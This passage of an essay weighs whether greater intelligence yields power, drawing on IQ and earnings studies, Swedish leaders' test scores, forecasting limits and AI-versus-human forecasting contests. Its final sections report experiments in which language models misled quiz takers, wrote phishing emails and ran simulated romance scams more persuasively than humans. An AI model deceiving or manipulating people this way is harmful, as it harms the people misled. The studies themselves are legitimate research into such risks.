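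In May 2026 Patel made a related argument about the most powerful people. He thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, mislead us about politics because they reward little besides strategic reasoning. He argues that Donald Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. He also points out that physicists don't run the world, and suspects that extreme power correlates less with abstract reasoning than with height. One reader asked him whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Patel and this reader can both be right if politicians need charm, ambition and nerve as well as intelligence, because the winners would then usually be intelligent but rarely the most intelligent people.

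### What test scores predict

In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter combined decades of research and estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Their estimate includes a large correction, because most researchers can study only people who already have the job. Any argument from the abilities of presidents or billionaires has the same problem, because it considers only people who succeeded.

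Suppose nine people want to enter parliament. Each has a score of 1, 2 or 3 for intelligence and for charm, with one person for every combination, and success in office is the sum of the two scores. Among all nine, the correlation between intelligence and success is 0.71. If the party accepts only people with a total of at least 5, three get in, with intelligence and charm scores of (3, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 3). Among these three, that correlation is only 0.50. Intelligence and charm were unrelated among the nine, but among the three their correlation is −0.50. Someone who studied only members of parliament would underrate intelligence and might conclude that clever people lack charm.

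For an employer who hires by test score, a standard formula gives the size of the effect:

$$r_{\text{hired}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between test score and performance among all applicants, and $u$ is the spread of scores among the people hired divided by the spread among all applicants. If the employer hires only the top-scoring tenth of applicants, $u$ is about 0.41, and a correlation of 0.5 among applicants shrinks to 0.23 among those hired.

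Psychologists run the formula backwards to estimate $r$ from studies of employees. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that their field had often corrected far too much. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), by the same team, explains that researchers tested existing staff in about 80 per cent of the studies, and that employers had hardly ever chosen those staff by that test. Their scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so there is little to correct. But earlier researchers had corrected all the studies by an amount that suited only the other 20 per cent. An observed correlation of 0.25 rises to 0.36 if $u$ is two-thirds, but only to 0.26 if $u$ is 0.95.

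Sackett and colleagues reduced the estimated correlation between mental ability and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and estimated it at 0.22. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the older statistical corrections and the higher estimate. Sackett and colleagues are probably right that a correction should fit the sample, though 0.22 may be somewhat low for employers who had already picked clever staff by other means, such as school grades.

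An employer who hires the best scorer of ten applicants can expect a gain in performance of 0.34 standard deviations if the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.22, and 0.79 if it is 0.51. At the lower estimate, ability tests predict performance less well than structured interviews (0.42), in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, but much better than years of experience (0.07). The correlation between mental ability and chess skill is also 0.22, so differences in intelligence seem to matter about as much in an ordinary job as in chess.

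These averages might not reflect what happens among the most able people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, followed American children who, at about the age of 12, did exceptionally well on a test meant for university applicants. The psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow found that people in the top 0.01 per cent of ability went on to achieve much more than people who were only in the top 1 per cent, as measured by achievements such as doctorates, publications and patents. If extra intelligence stopped helping once someone was in the top 1 per cent, the two groups should have done about equally well.

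Universities select students with similar tests, so a high score itself helps a person get a doctorate. Patents are better evidence, because patent examiners don't ask for test results. But both are achievements in science and technology, where most people already expect intelligence to be useful, and we can learn little from them about who gains authority over others.

### Do the highest earners have the highest scores?

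Sweden, Finland and Norway used to test the cognitive ability of nearly all young men for military service, so economists can compare a man's score at 18 or 19 with his income decades later. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, did this for 59,000 Swedish men. Ability rose clearly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, but levelled off above that at about one standard deviation above average. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. According to Fortune (2023), the researchers concluded that family resources or luck are more likely than ability to explain extreme success.

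In a draft reply, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), the Finnish economist Marko Terviö compared Finnish men at the same ages and found no plateau. Average ability rose more steeply towards the top of the earnings range, and among the highest-paid 1 per cent, 29 per cent had the best possible score on the nine-point scale. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) added Norway and covered more than 350,000 men in each country. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1 per cent of earners scored one standard deviation above men with middling pay. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any men with the lowest scores became top earners.

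Terviö could not explain why Sweden differs. He suggests that rich Swedes may report more of their income as returns on capital, which would keep it out of their recorded earnings, or that some future top earners didn't try hard on the test. The levelling-off may therefore be peculiar to one country's records, and is weak evidence for a general rule that ability stops mattering.

In all three countries the highest earners average about one standard deviation above the middle in ability, which is roughly what a correlation of 0.4 between ability and earnings would produce. If both, suitably rescaled, follow a bell curve, the top 1 per cent of earners average 2.67 standard deviations above the middle in earnings. Their average ability is then 2.67 times the correlation, or 1.07 standard deviations above the middle. It could reach 2.67 only if nothing except ability affected pay.

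Pay can also rise without any change in ability. *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, by Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, uses Swedish test scores to check whether finance attracted cleverer people as its wages soared. It finds no improvement in talent, on average or among the best, and concludes that people in finance were capturing a growing surplus. This supports the sceptic's story about Goldman Sachs, in which a trader's position matters more than skill.

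### Executives, politicians and doctors

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compares politicians with other professions using the Swedish military scores. Men took a written cognitive test, and psychologists interviewed those with at least a middling result and scored their leadership, based on traits such as perseverance and calm under stress. The table shows average scores for 2011, both on scales from 1 to 9. The averages for all men are about 5.1 for the cognitive score and 5.3 for leadership.

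| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
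| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |

Barak and Edelman use these figures to argue that an AI system would make a better engineer than chief executive, partly because they think intelligence helps less with long-term decisions. Doctors and economists outscore the people who run companies and the country, yet earn less than most of them. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on the ability to process information, leaders would score in the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. The heads of the largest companies score only about 0.84 standard deviations above average.

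But the standard of 0.1 per cent is too strict. The table's largest companies had 1,470 chief executives, or about one in 4,000 Swedes of working age. If companies had ranked everyone by overall suitability and taken the top one in 4,000, those chosen would average about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. They would average 3 standard deviations above the mean on the test only if the correlation between test score and suitability were about 0.8. The chief executives' actual average of 0.84 standard deviations implies a correlation of about 0.23. This estimate is rough, because companies don't rank everyone, but it is close to the recent estimates for ordinary jobs.

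Barak and Edelman think it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer bosses, because the pay is high enough to attract them. But a boss must also be able to lead. If intelligence and leadership ability were independent, only one man in 400 would be in the top 5 per cent for both. In Sweden the correlation is 0.34, so such men are more common than that but still rare, and many of them may prefer to become surgeons. The comparison with doctors is also uneven, because medical schools select students largely by grades and tests, while voters and company boards do not.

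Scores rise with rank, as one would expect if ability helped. Among chief executives they rise from 5.8 in the smallest companies to 6.7 in the largest, and among politicians from 5.5 for unsuccessful council candidates to 6.4 for members of parliament. Some of the rise among executives may occur because larger companies prefer people with degrees, since the heads of the largest companies had nearly two more years of schooling than those of the smallest.

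Barak and Edelman can reasonably infer that leaders need much besides the kind of thinking a written test measures, and their opponents that such thinking helps people reach the top. Neither side can learn from these men how a mind far beyond the human range would do as a chief executive, because nobody in the sample had one.

Patel's remark about height does not hold for executives. *Chief Executives* (2014), a blog post about another study of Swedish conscripts, puts the heads of large companies about 1 standard deviation above average in cognitive ability, 1.5 in personality traits such as those in the leadership interview, and only 0.5 in height. Science Norway reports that top Swedish executives are in the top 5 per cent of the population on a combination of such traits, although one of the researchers denied that they were a cognitive elite.

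### The king's sons in Sweden

In the LessWrong debate, one critic observed that Bill Gates and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, were both highly intelligent. The sceptic replied that tall people and people with symmetrical faces are more successful too. All these traits, including intelligence, might be signs of a healthy childhood in a prosperous home, which could be the real cause of success.

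Siblings usually grow up in the same home, so comparing them helps to test whether family background explains the link between intelligence and political office. Dal Bó and colleagues found that elected politicians scored well above their own brothers. This gap was 70 per cent as large as the one between the politicians and the whole population. If family background explained everything, there would have been no gap between brothers. An illness that affected only one brother could still have lowered both his score and his chances of being elected, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the difference.

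Politicians could be abler than their brothers even if only elite families had access to office. Sceptics doubt that ability helps people from other families, so it matters which families the politicians came from. The fathers of Swedish councillors had almost exactly the same spread of incomes as other men of their generation. On average they were at the 51st percentile, while the fathers of members of parliament were at the 60th. So in Swedish local politics, candidates came from nearly every kind of family, and the parties still promoted the abler people.

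Doctors and the heads of large companies came from much richer families than politicians did, so those careers fit the sceptic's claim of a small pool better. Sweden is also a stable democracy with free universities, and Dal Bó and colleagues warn against applying their results to the rest of the world. A similar comparison in a country with hereditary rulers might well support the sceptic. How much intelligence contributes to power seems to depend a great deal on who is allowed to compete.

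### When other people collect the reward

Richard Trevithick, who pioneered the high-pressure steam engine, died poor in 1833 and was buried in an unmarked grave. Patel uses him to argue that a society can gain a great deal from its members' ability even if those members don't. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and their inventions helped it to build an empire. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators between 1948 and 2001 kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations. Almost all the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products.

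If so, an inventor's income is a poor measure of how useful the inventor's thinking was. A related argument by the sceptic has the same weakness. The sceptic points out that internet companies hire many of the best mathematicians and programmers and mostly use them to compete for customers, and argues that if science needed these people more, scientific institutions would outbid the internet companies. One critic answered that a salary depends on how much an employee adds to the employer's revenue. A university can't charge everyone who benefits from a theorem, and many clever people will accept less money to be professors.

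Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while average IQ correlates strongly with the prosperity of nations. Jones thinks that people in societies with higher average IQ save more and cooperate better. But a stronger correlation between averages doesn't prove that people benefit from their neighbours' ability. Good and bad luck largely cancel out in an average over millions of people, so the correlation would rise even if everyone kept the full benefit of their own intelligence. Comparing the size of the gains is more informative.

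Researchers also dispute the data on national IQ. The best-known tables rely on small groups of schoolchildren for some countries and on guesses based on neighbouring countries' scores for others. International tests of school pupils and adults are more reliable because they use representative samples and ask the same questions everywhere. But they measure learned skills rather than a fixed capacity.

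The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared pupils' test scores in mathematics and science with economic growth in 50 countries between 1960 and 2000. Where scores were one standard deviation higher, income per person grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. If two countries start equally rich and one grows by 4 per cent a year while the other grows by 2, the first is more than twice as rich after 40 years. By comparison, Hanushek, Woessmann and others found that among adults in 23 countries, workers whose numeracy was one standard deviation higher earned about 18 per cent more.

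The difference could mean that people's skills greatly benefit others. But countries with good schools often have honest courts and stable governments too, and growth pays for better schools, so the true effect of skill on growth is probably smaller than the comparison implies. Unless it is very much smaller, a nation still gains more from its members' skills than those members gain in wages.

### Does intelligence work only against other intelligence?

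The sceptic fell back on the claim that intelligence helps only in contests with other minds. The sceptic added that even in these contests, defenders improve as attackers do and newcomers don't compete on fair terms, so the people already in charge stay in charge.

Cyberattacks in 2026 test the sceptic's point about defenders fairly directly. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. The sceptic was right that defences exist, but the rise in attacks suggests that many organisations had not put them in place. Better defensive tools protect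 only the organisations that use them, and attackers can target the others.

Even a careful defender has a harder task than an attacker. If a company has 200 computers and keeps each one up to date 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all 200 are up to date on a given day is only about 13 per cent, so an attacker who can check them all will find a weak one on most days. But once a software company has repaired a flaw, nobody can use it against an up-to-date machine. Better thinking may therefore favour attackers for some months and then defenders for years.

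Many dealings between people are not zero-sum. In a well-known example from books on negotiation, two people quarrel over an orange. They could cut it in half, but if they ask what each wants it for, they may discover that one wants the juice and the other needs the peel for a cake, so each can have everything they wanted.

Other problems have no opponent. In the 1840s, women in one maternity clinic at Vienna's General Hospital died of childbed fever far more often than women in the clinic next door. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis ruled out several explanations, including crowding, because the safer clinic was more crowded. Then a colleague died of a similar illness after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis realised that the doctors and students in the dangerous clinic came to their patients straight from dissecting corpses, while the midwives next door did not. In May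 1847 he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the death rate fell from 18 per cent in April to about 2 per cent in June.

Semmelweis's discovery saved women from childbed fever without anyone else having to lose, so intelligence is not useful only in contests. But he gained neither money nor power from it. He lost his post in Vienna in 1849, most leading doctors rejected his explanation, and he died in an asylum in 1865. In hospitals where he had no authority, doctors kept carrying the disease from the dissecting room to the ward.

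## Whether the future and other people are too unpredictable for intelligence to help

Barak and Edelman argue that better thinking is less useful to a president than to an engineer, because the further ahead people look, the more the outcome depends on things they can't know. Semmelweis could tell within weeks that washing hands worked, but a government that reforms pensions may wait thirty years for the result, and by then wars, inventions and elections will have made many of its assumptions wrong. Beyond some point, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule of thumb.

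Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if others can judge the result on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. Maximising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge a plan for it with confidence until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman accept that a machine might one day make such plans, but doubt that it would have much advantage over people who use AI for short-term work.

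One thought experiment compares two competing companies, one with a human boss who has AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human boss can follow the reasoning and check whether the share rises. To do much better than the human boss, an AI boss would need strategies like a chess engine's queen sacrifice, which only an enormous tree of moves and replies can justify. The company would have to follow such a strategy blindly for years, through events that the tree didn't include.

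One reader objected that a machine needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage. This is true, but the machine also has to recognise that strategy beforehand among many that only look brilliant. Another reader doubted that engineers and scientists think less far ahead than leaders. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many companies care mostly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election. If this reader is right, a difference in planning horizon can't explain why Swedish doctors outscore Swedish executives on cognitive tests.

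### Errors that double

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz repeated part of a computer weather simulation by typing in numbers from a printout. The printout showed 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. After a couple of simulated months, the two runs no longer resembled each other. In a chaotic system like this one, small errors grow in proportion to their size, so they keep doubling.

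If an error starts at size $e$ and doubles every day, the number of days until it reaches size $E$ is

$$T = \log_2 \frac{E}{e}$$

Suppose forecasters measure the wind with an error of 0.01 metres per second, and a forecast is useless once the error reaches 10 metres per second. If the error grows a thousandfold every ten days, the forecast is useful for ten days. Instruments a thousand times better would extend it to 20 days, and instruments a million times better to 30. To forecast a year ahead, the forecasters would need an initial error no larger than 10 metres per second divided by a 110-digit number.

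Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because errors in small features such as single clouds double much faster than errors in large storms. Each halving of the starting error therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving adds a day, the second half a day, the third a quarter, and so on, better instruments can't add more than two days in total. Meteorologists usually put the resulting limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that forecasts for the middle latitudes were useful for about ten days, and that cutting the starting errors to a tenth would add up to five more days.

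Better methods have kept improving weather forecasts within that limit. Forecasts have improved by roughly one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. In December 2024 Google DeepMind described GenCast, a machine-learning model trained on decades of past weather. It beat the leading conventional system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures, for forecasts of up to 15 days.

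Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim (2025) used another such model, GraphCast, to test the two-week limit. For each of a year's forecasts, they adjusted the estimate of the starting weather until GraphCast's prediction matched what happened as closely as possible. The average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. Forecasters can't use this method, because they would need to know next month's weather to find the adjustment. But if the adjusted estimates were closer to the true starting weather, the limit may be longer than meteorologists thought.

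Some of the adjustments probably just cancelled GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21 per cent, with the largest reduction on the fourth day. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. A model with this fault makes the atmosphere look more predictable than it is, so the two-week limit is in question but has not been disproved.

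Forecasts of human affairs also become less accurate the further ahead they look, though no equation describes the decline as one does for doubling errors. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political forecasts were close to chance about five years ahead. In later tournaments, he identified a small group of unusually accurate amateurs, whom he called superforecasters. He and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that this group predicted events 300 days away more accurately than ordinary participants predicted events 100 days away. Better thinking therefore tripled how far ahead people could usefully forecast, but came nowhere near removing the limit. Barak and Edelman cite Tetlock's advice to focus on moderately difficult questions, since effort is wasted on very easy or hopeless ones.

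### Steering instead of forecasting

To reach a distant goal, people don't have to predict everything that will happen on the way. If a boat is one kilometre off course and the error doubles every day, it will be 1,024 kilometres off after ten days. But if a sailor corrects its position to within one kilometre every morning, it will never be more than two kilometres off, however long the voyage, because she only needs to forecast one day at a time.

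Chaos may even help someone who can act, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. In the early 1980s, NASA's engineers wanted to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet, but it had little fuel. They changed its path with small burns and five passes by the Moon, and it flew through the comet's tail in 1985. The same sensitivity to small changes that makes chaotic systems hard to predict saved them most of the fuel. They could use it only because they could calculate the path precisely, so intelligence was more valuable there than in a less sensitive system.

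People can also make the future easier to predict, or they can choose plans that work tolerably in most futures. A farmer who digs an irrigation channel no longer needs to know when it will rain, and a manufacturer who signs a five-year contract for steel doesn't have to guess its price. An engineer can design a flood barrier for the range of likely storms without knowing when any of them will come.

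These methods fail when feedback is slow or mistakes are irreversible. A pension reformer may learn of an error only after the money is gone, and a general can't take back an invasion. Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest for such decisions. They also point out that long horizons make it hard for a machine to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about 60 per cent of ten-step attempts succeed, but only about 0.6 per cent of hundred-step attempts do, so the machine fails about 170 times for each success it can learn from. Rewarding partial progress would remove much of this difficulty, as the clicking lock does for the thief, but someone has to find a measure of progress that predicts success.

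### Whether people are already near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far surpass people at chess, and attribute this mainly to the slowness of human calculation. They think speed is irrelevant in most other areas. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the rest. They therefore expect few real tasks in which AI will leave people as far behind as it has in chess. In many tasks, they argue, a high level of error is unavoidable and people already do nearly as well as possible.

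They make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. They concede that it is unclear how much allowance to make for small human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting (being right more or less often than one's stated probabilities imply).

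Forecasters often measure error by squaring the difference between the probability they gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Let $p$ be the best probability that anyone could give on the available evidence, and $f$ the probability that a forecaster actually gives. The average error is then

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

No forecaster can reduce the first part. If $p$ is 0.7 and the forecaster says 0.6, the average error is 0.21 plus 0.01, and even a perfect mind could remove only the 0.01, which is less than 5 per cent of the total. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about forecasting even if a machine thought far better than any person.

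But $p$ is hard to know. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a large set of events a 70 per cent chance, and 70 per cent of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has an average error of 0.21, all of which looks irreducible. A second forecaster reads more documents and finds that half the events had a 90 per cent chance and the other half had a 50 per cent chance. The second forecaster's average error is 0.17. Almost a fifth of the first forecaster's error was due to missing information or analysis, and no one could have discovered this from the first forecaster's record alone.

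Writers at AI Futures Project agree that some forecasting error is irreducible, but see no reason why the limit should be at the human level. The best forecaster in a village of 100 people will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Treating the current champion as the limit is like seeing the fastest human sprinter and concluding that nothing can travel faster. They add that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at professional pundits, in 2010 at individual superforecasters, and in 2020 at teams of superforecasters without software.

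This history is a good reason to distrust any claim that people have reached the limit. But it doesn't show how much room for improvement remains, because each champion in a long series can beat the last by a smaller margin. AI Futures Project grants that forecasting was a well-chosen example and that it may have little room left for improvement.

### The forecasting record

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run regular contests between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. It combines each group's forecasts into a team forecast and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions. Typical questions in the wider tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date.

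On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A score of −20 means that the professionals' probabilities were typically about 22 per cent higher than the bots', such as 61 per cent compared with 50 per cent.

| Questions from | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
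|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 | no |

In mid-2025 Metaculus reported that professional forecasters were significantly better than bots, and that the bots showed no clear trend towards catching up. Within a year the gap had almost vanished. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, treats the professionals' latest lead of 0.26 points as far too small to show that they were really better. If the two teams had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time.

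The individual results favour people somewhat more. In spring, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, and in summer four did. Combining forecasts evidently helped the bots up to a point, but in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals because the weaker bots lowered the average.

People and machines compete individually in the Metaculus Cup on about fifty forecasting questions. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer cup. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). AI systems held the top two places when the cup ended in September. No AI had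 won before, according to Agence France-Presse.

Luck matters a great deal over fifty questions, and many bots enter, so one of them might win even if the best people were slightly better on average. The opposite bias affects results for ordinary models. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own bots came 37th of 551 in the summer cup of 2025, but it would also have ranked 37th among the 51 people who had answered most of the questions.

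ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above them on the market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events.

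The institute also said that the comparison's main weakness is that the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that it has not seen AI match superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a further problem with the market questions, which is that forecasters could see a recent market price. Copying that price would score about 70.9 on the test's scale. ForecastBench's own models typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50 per cent. With the price they typically scored 68.1, still less than copying it would have scored.

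Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price and found 442 significantly worse. None was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of so many sets will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price, with scores of 76.6 and 75.6. The two may well be equally good, but on these questions both added only a little to the information already in the price. We would expect this if irreducible error were high, although market prices are themselves the work of many careful people, some of whom now use AI.

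### Matching the best people and far surpassing them

*AI is Not Normal Technology* is premature in describing Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting as already falsified or about to be. In the spring 2026 Metaculus contest, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the bots' score against professional forecasters ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Even at the upper end, the bots' probabilities for what happened would be only about 2.4 per cent higher than the professionals'. Chess engines, by contrast, can beat grandmasters after giving up a knight. The bots have caught up with the best human forecasters, but the results so far are compatible with a limit just above the human level.

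They are equally compatible with machines that are passing the human level on their way up, since machines that improve steadily will match people at some point whether or not a limit is near. A post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, proposes treating the next year or two as the test. If AI levels off, the human level may be special in forecasting, and perhaps in persuasion and research too. If it keeps improving, there will be less reason to expect AI to stop at the human level in other skills. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a reprint from The Economist, similarly raises the question of whether some limits on prediction apply to people and machines alike.

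The way AI systems caught up with human forecasters counts against one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because speed turned out to matter. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had thought that AI lacked the judgement people acquire from living in the world. He now thinks that people often use judgement as a shortcut, because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board. A faster system can gather more information in the same time, and more information can reduce an error that looked irreducible.

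AI forecasts can be very useful even when they are only as accurate as human ones, because they are faster and cheaper. Astral Codex Ten asked an AI system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system read 212 sources and estimated 7 per cent, in five minutes and for $8. A second system estimated 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10 per cent. A team of superforecasters might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so hardly anyone would hire one to assess a charity they had read about in the news.

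Someone choosing a strategy also needs to know how the probability of an event would change if they acted differently. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on standard questions, but lists these conditional forecasts among those on which researchers still have to test it. One such question is how the result of the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These questions are also harder to score, because only one of the possible election results will happen.

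### Persuasion with something at stake

Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence helps much with manipulation. They argue that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows how little a large advantage in intelligence can achieve. But dog trainers regularly get dogs to give up bones, usually by offering meat. They search for and select something the dog wants more than the bone, and a trainer who knows dogs will find it sooner than a stranger who relies on argument.

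Narayanan and Kapoor object to the usual tests of persuasion because the people in them have little to lose. In one set of tests, researchers asked participants whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI system, or tried to get them to give a £20 bonus to charity. Many people give to charity anyway, so a donation shows little about whether a machine could talk them into something dangerous.

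Most of the large experiments since then have the same limitation. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate political and social issues online with either another person or the language model GPT-4. Some debaters received basic facts about their opponent, such as age, education and party. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that its opponent would come to agree with it more were 81 per cent higher than with a human debater. Where GPT-4 and human debaters were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64 per cent of the time. Without the facts it had no clear advantage, and human debaters gained nothing from having them.

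Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments, with almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. After talking with a model, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The most persuasive set-up moved them by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at first. It persuaded them mainly by making many factual claims, about 30 per cent of which were inaccurate.

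Choosing a president matters more than rating a policy, and people changed their minds less about it. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with an AI system that supported Kamala Harris shifted likely Trump voters towards her by about 4 points out of 100. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points. All these people only reported an opinion or intention, without having to give anything up.

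More than 1,200 people took part in a quiz experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), which paid bonuses for correct answers. While some of them answered, a human or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The human persuaders could also earn a bonus for success. When the aim was a wrong answer, people followed Claude 46 per cent of the time and the human persuaders 35 per cent. The people Claude misled answered less accurately and so earned less.

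This is persuasion against self-interest of the kind that matters for fraud, where the victim doesn't know that the choice is harmful. But the sums were small, and the human persuaders were ordinary participants, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained persuaders. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) compared AI with human experts by sending 101 people emails designed to make them click on a link, as criminals do to steal passwords. Emails that AI wrote and targeted automatically got 54 per cent of their recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, while ordinary junk emails got 12 per cent.

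In the experiment closest to a real fraud, Gilad Gressel and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which a stranger becomes a victim's friend or lover online before asking for money. For a week, participants exchanged messages with human operators and with an AI system, without being told which was which. They trusted the AI system more, and 46 per cent complied with its request, while 18 per cent complied with the human operators' request. The study was small, and for ethical reasons the request was harmless.

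Machines have therefore matched trained people at getting others to click carelessly, and beaten untrained people at getting others to lose a small bonus. Researchers cannot ethically test whether a machine could get people to give up their savings. Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction looks weaker than their first, but it has not clearly failed. A program can also write to millions of people a day, whereas an expert can write to only a few, so the program would be very useful to a criminal even if it were no more persuasive than the expert.

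### Understanding people without being one

The sceptic's third step was that modelling people might take prohibitive effort for a mind unlike ours. Language models are fairly close to such a mind. They have no human body or childhood, and their information about people comes from learning to predict text.

The sceptic was right that a human brain has an enormous head start, because a person learns to understand other people from vastly less text than an AI system does. Barak and Edelman estimated that a worker reads about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, and they expected future systems to learn from about a trillion, or about 500,000 years of reading. (They write 5 million years, but their own figures give 500,000.) But a company has to pay for the training only once, and can then use the same model in millions of conversations.

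It is less clear whether the machines persuade by understanding the person they are talking to. In Salvi's debates, GPT-4 did better when it had information about its opponent, which suggests it could adapt its arguments. But in Hackenburg's far larger experiments, personal information added less than one point on average. A machine could persuade many people by giving them all the same facts.

Predicting people's behaviour is a more direct test of the sceptic's premise. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) described 70 survey experiments to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the results. The experiments had measured how different messages affected the answers of representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. The correlation remained high for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained, so it can't simply have remembered them.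 GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters.

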